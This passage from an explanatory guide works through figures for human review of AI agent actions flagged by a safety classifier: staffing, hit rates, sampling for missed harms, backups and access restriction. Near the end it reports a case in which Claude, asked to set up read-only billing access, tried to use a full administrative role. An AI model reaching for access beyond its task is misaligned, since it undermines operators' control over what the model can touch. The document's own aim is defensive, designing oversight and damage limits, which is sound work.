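If each person reviews for four hours a day, the company needs seven people. Each would review about 109 items, in seven or eight half-hour blocks of 15 items, and spend the rest of the day on other work. If one person were ill, the other six would each need to review for about four and a quarter hours, so it would be sensible to train an eighth.

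The three kinds of item should arrive in one queue without labels. Only about one in 9,000 of the unflagged actions is harmful, so a reviewer who knew that an item was unflagged would have little reason to look hard. If 45 of the 60 daily test items are harmful and 15 are harmless lookalikes, about one item in eight in the mixed queue is harmful. The team would see 225 harmful test items in a five-day week, enough to measure a hit rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. Each reviewer would need a little over three weeks to see 100 of them.

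The hit rate matters a great deal here because these reviewers can release actions that the classifier has held. If they catch 80% of the harmful actions, they would still release about nine a day, more than the classifier misses. The company could require a second, independent approval before releasing anything. If each reviewer wrongly stops 10% of harmless actions, the second reviewer would have about 420 items to read a day, adding 14 hours of work and bringing the team to ten people. At best, the number of harmful actions released would fall from nine a day to two, while wrong stops would rise from about 46 to 87. If three more salaries cost too much, the company could require the second approval only for irreversible actions.

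These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the classifier flagged 2% of harmless actions instead of about 0.9%, the queue would grow by more than 500 items a day and the team would need about 11 people, not counting second readers. The company should also expect flags to come in bursts. If it cuts review time from two minutes to 30 seconds whenever the queue is long, it will lose the advantage of filtering the stream.

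### What a random sample cannot find

The sample of 200 is meant to find harmful actions the classifier misses. There are 5.5 of these among the 49,500 unflagged actions, so the sample will contain one about every 45 days, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. By then about 250 missed harmful actions will have run, including the one in the sample, because unflagged actions run before anyone reads them.

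To find one missed harmful action a day, the company would have to read 9,000 unflagged actions a day, which would take 75 people a total of 300 hours. If the reviewers find nothing in 45 days, the company can conclude only that the classifier probably misses fewer than about 17 harmful actions a day. That limit is three times the true number.

Sampling the riskier actions more heavily would help the reviewer find missed harm. Suppose deletions and outgoing messages make up 2,000 of the unflagged actions and half of the missed harm. If the company drew all 200 sampled actions from these, it would find a harmful one about every four days but learn nothing about the other half of the missed harm. It should therefore still draw part of the sample at random from all unflagged actions.

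Even so, about 2,000 harmful actions a year will get past the classifier, so the company has to limit the damage in other ways. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents take reversible steps when the task allows, such as saving drafts, doing dry runs and moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them permanently. Regular backups protect against many of the remaining deletions and faulty edits, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. If one in ten of the missed actions would otherwise be irreversible, these measures could help in about 200 cases a year.

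Backups and a recycle bin can't undo a leaked password or a message that a customer has read, so the company has to prevent these by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic describes an internal case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier caught Claude trying to use a role with full administrative control. If the agent's own account had lacked the power to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even without the classifier.

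In the web shop case, too, if the agent had been able to write only to the project's code and the temporary folder, action 8 would have failed with an error message, whether or not the reviewer knew what was in `old-exports`.
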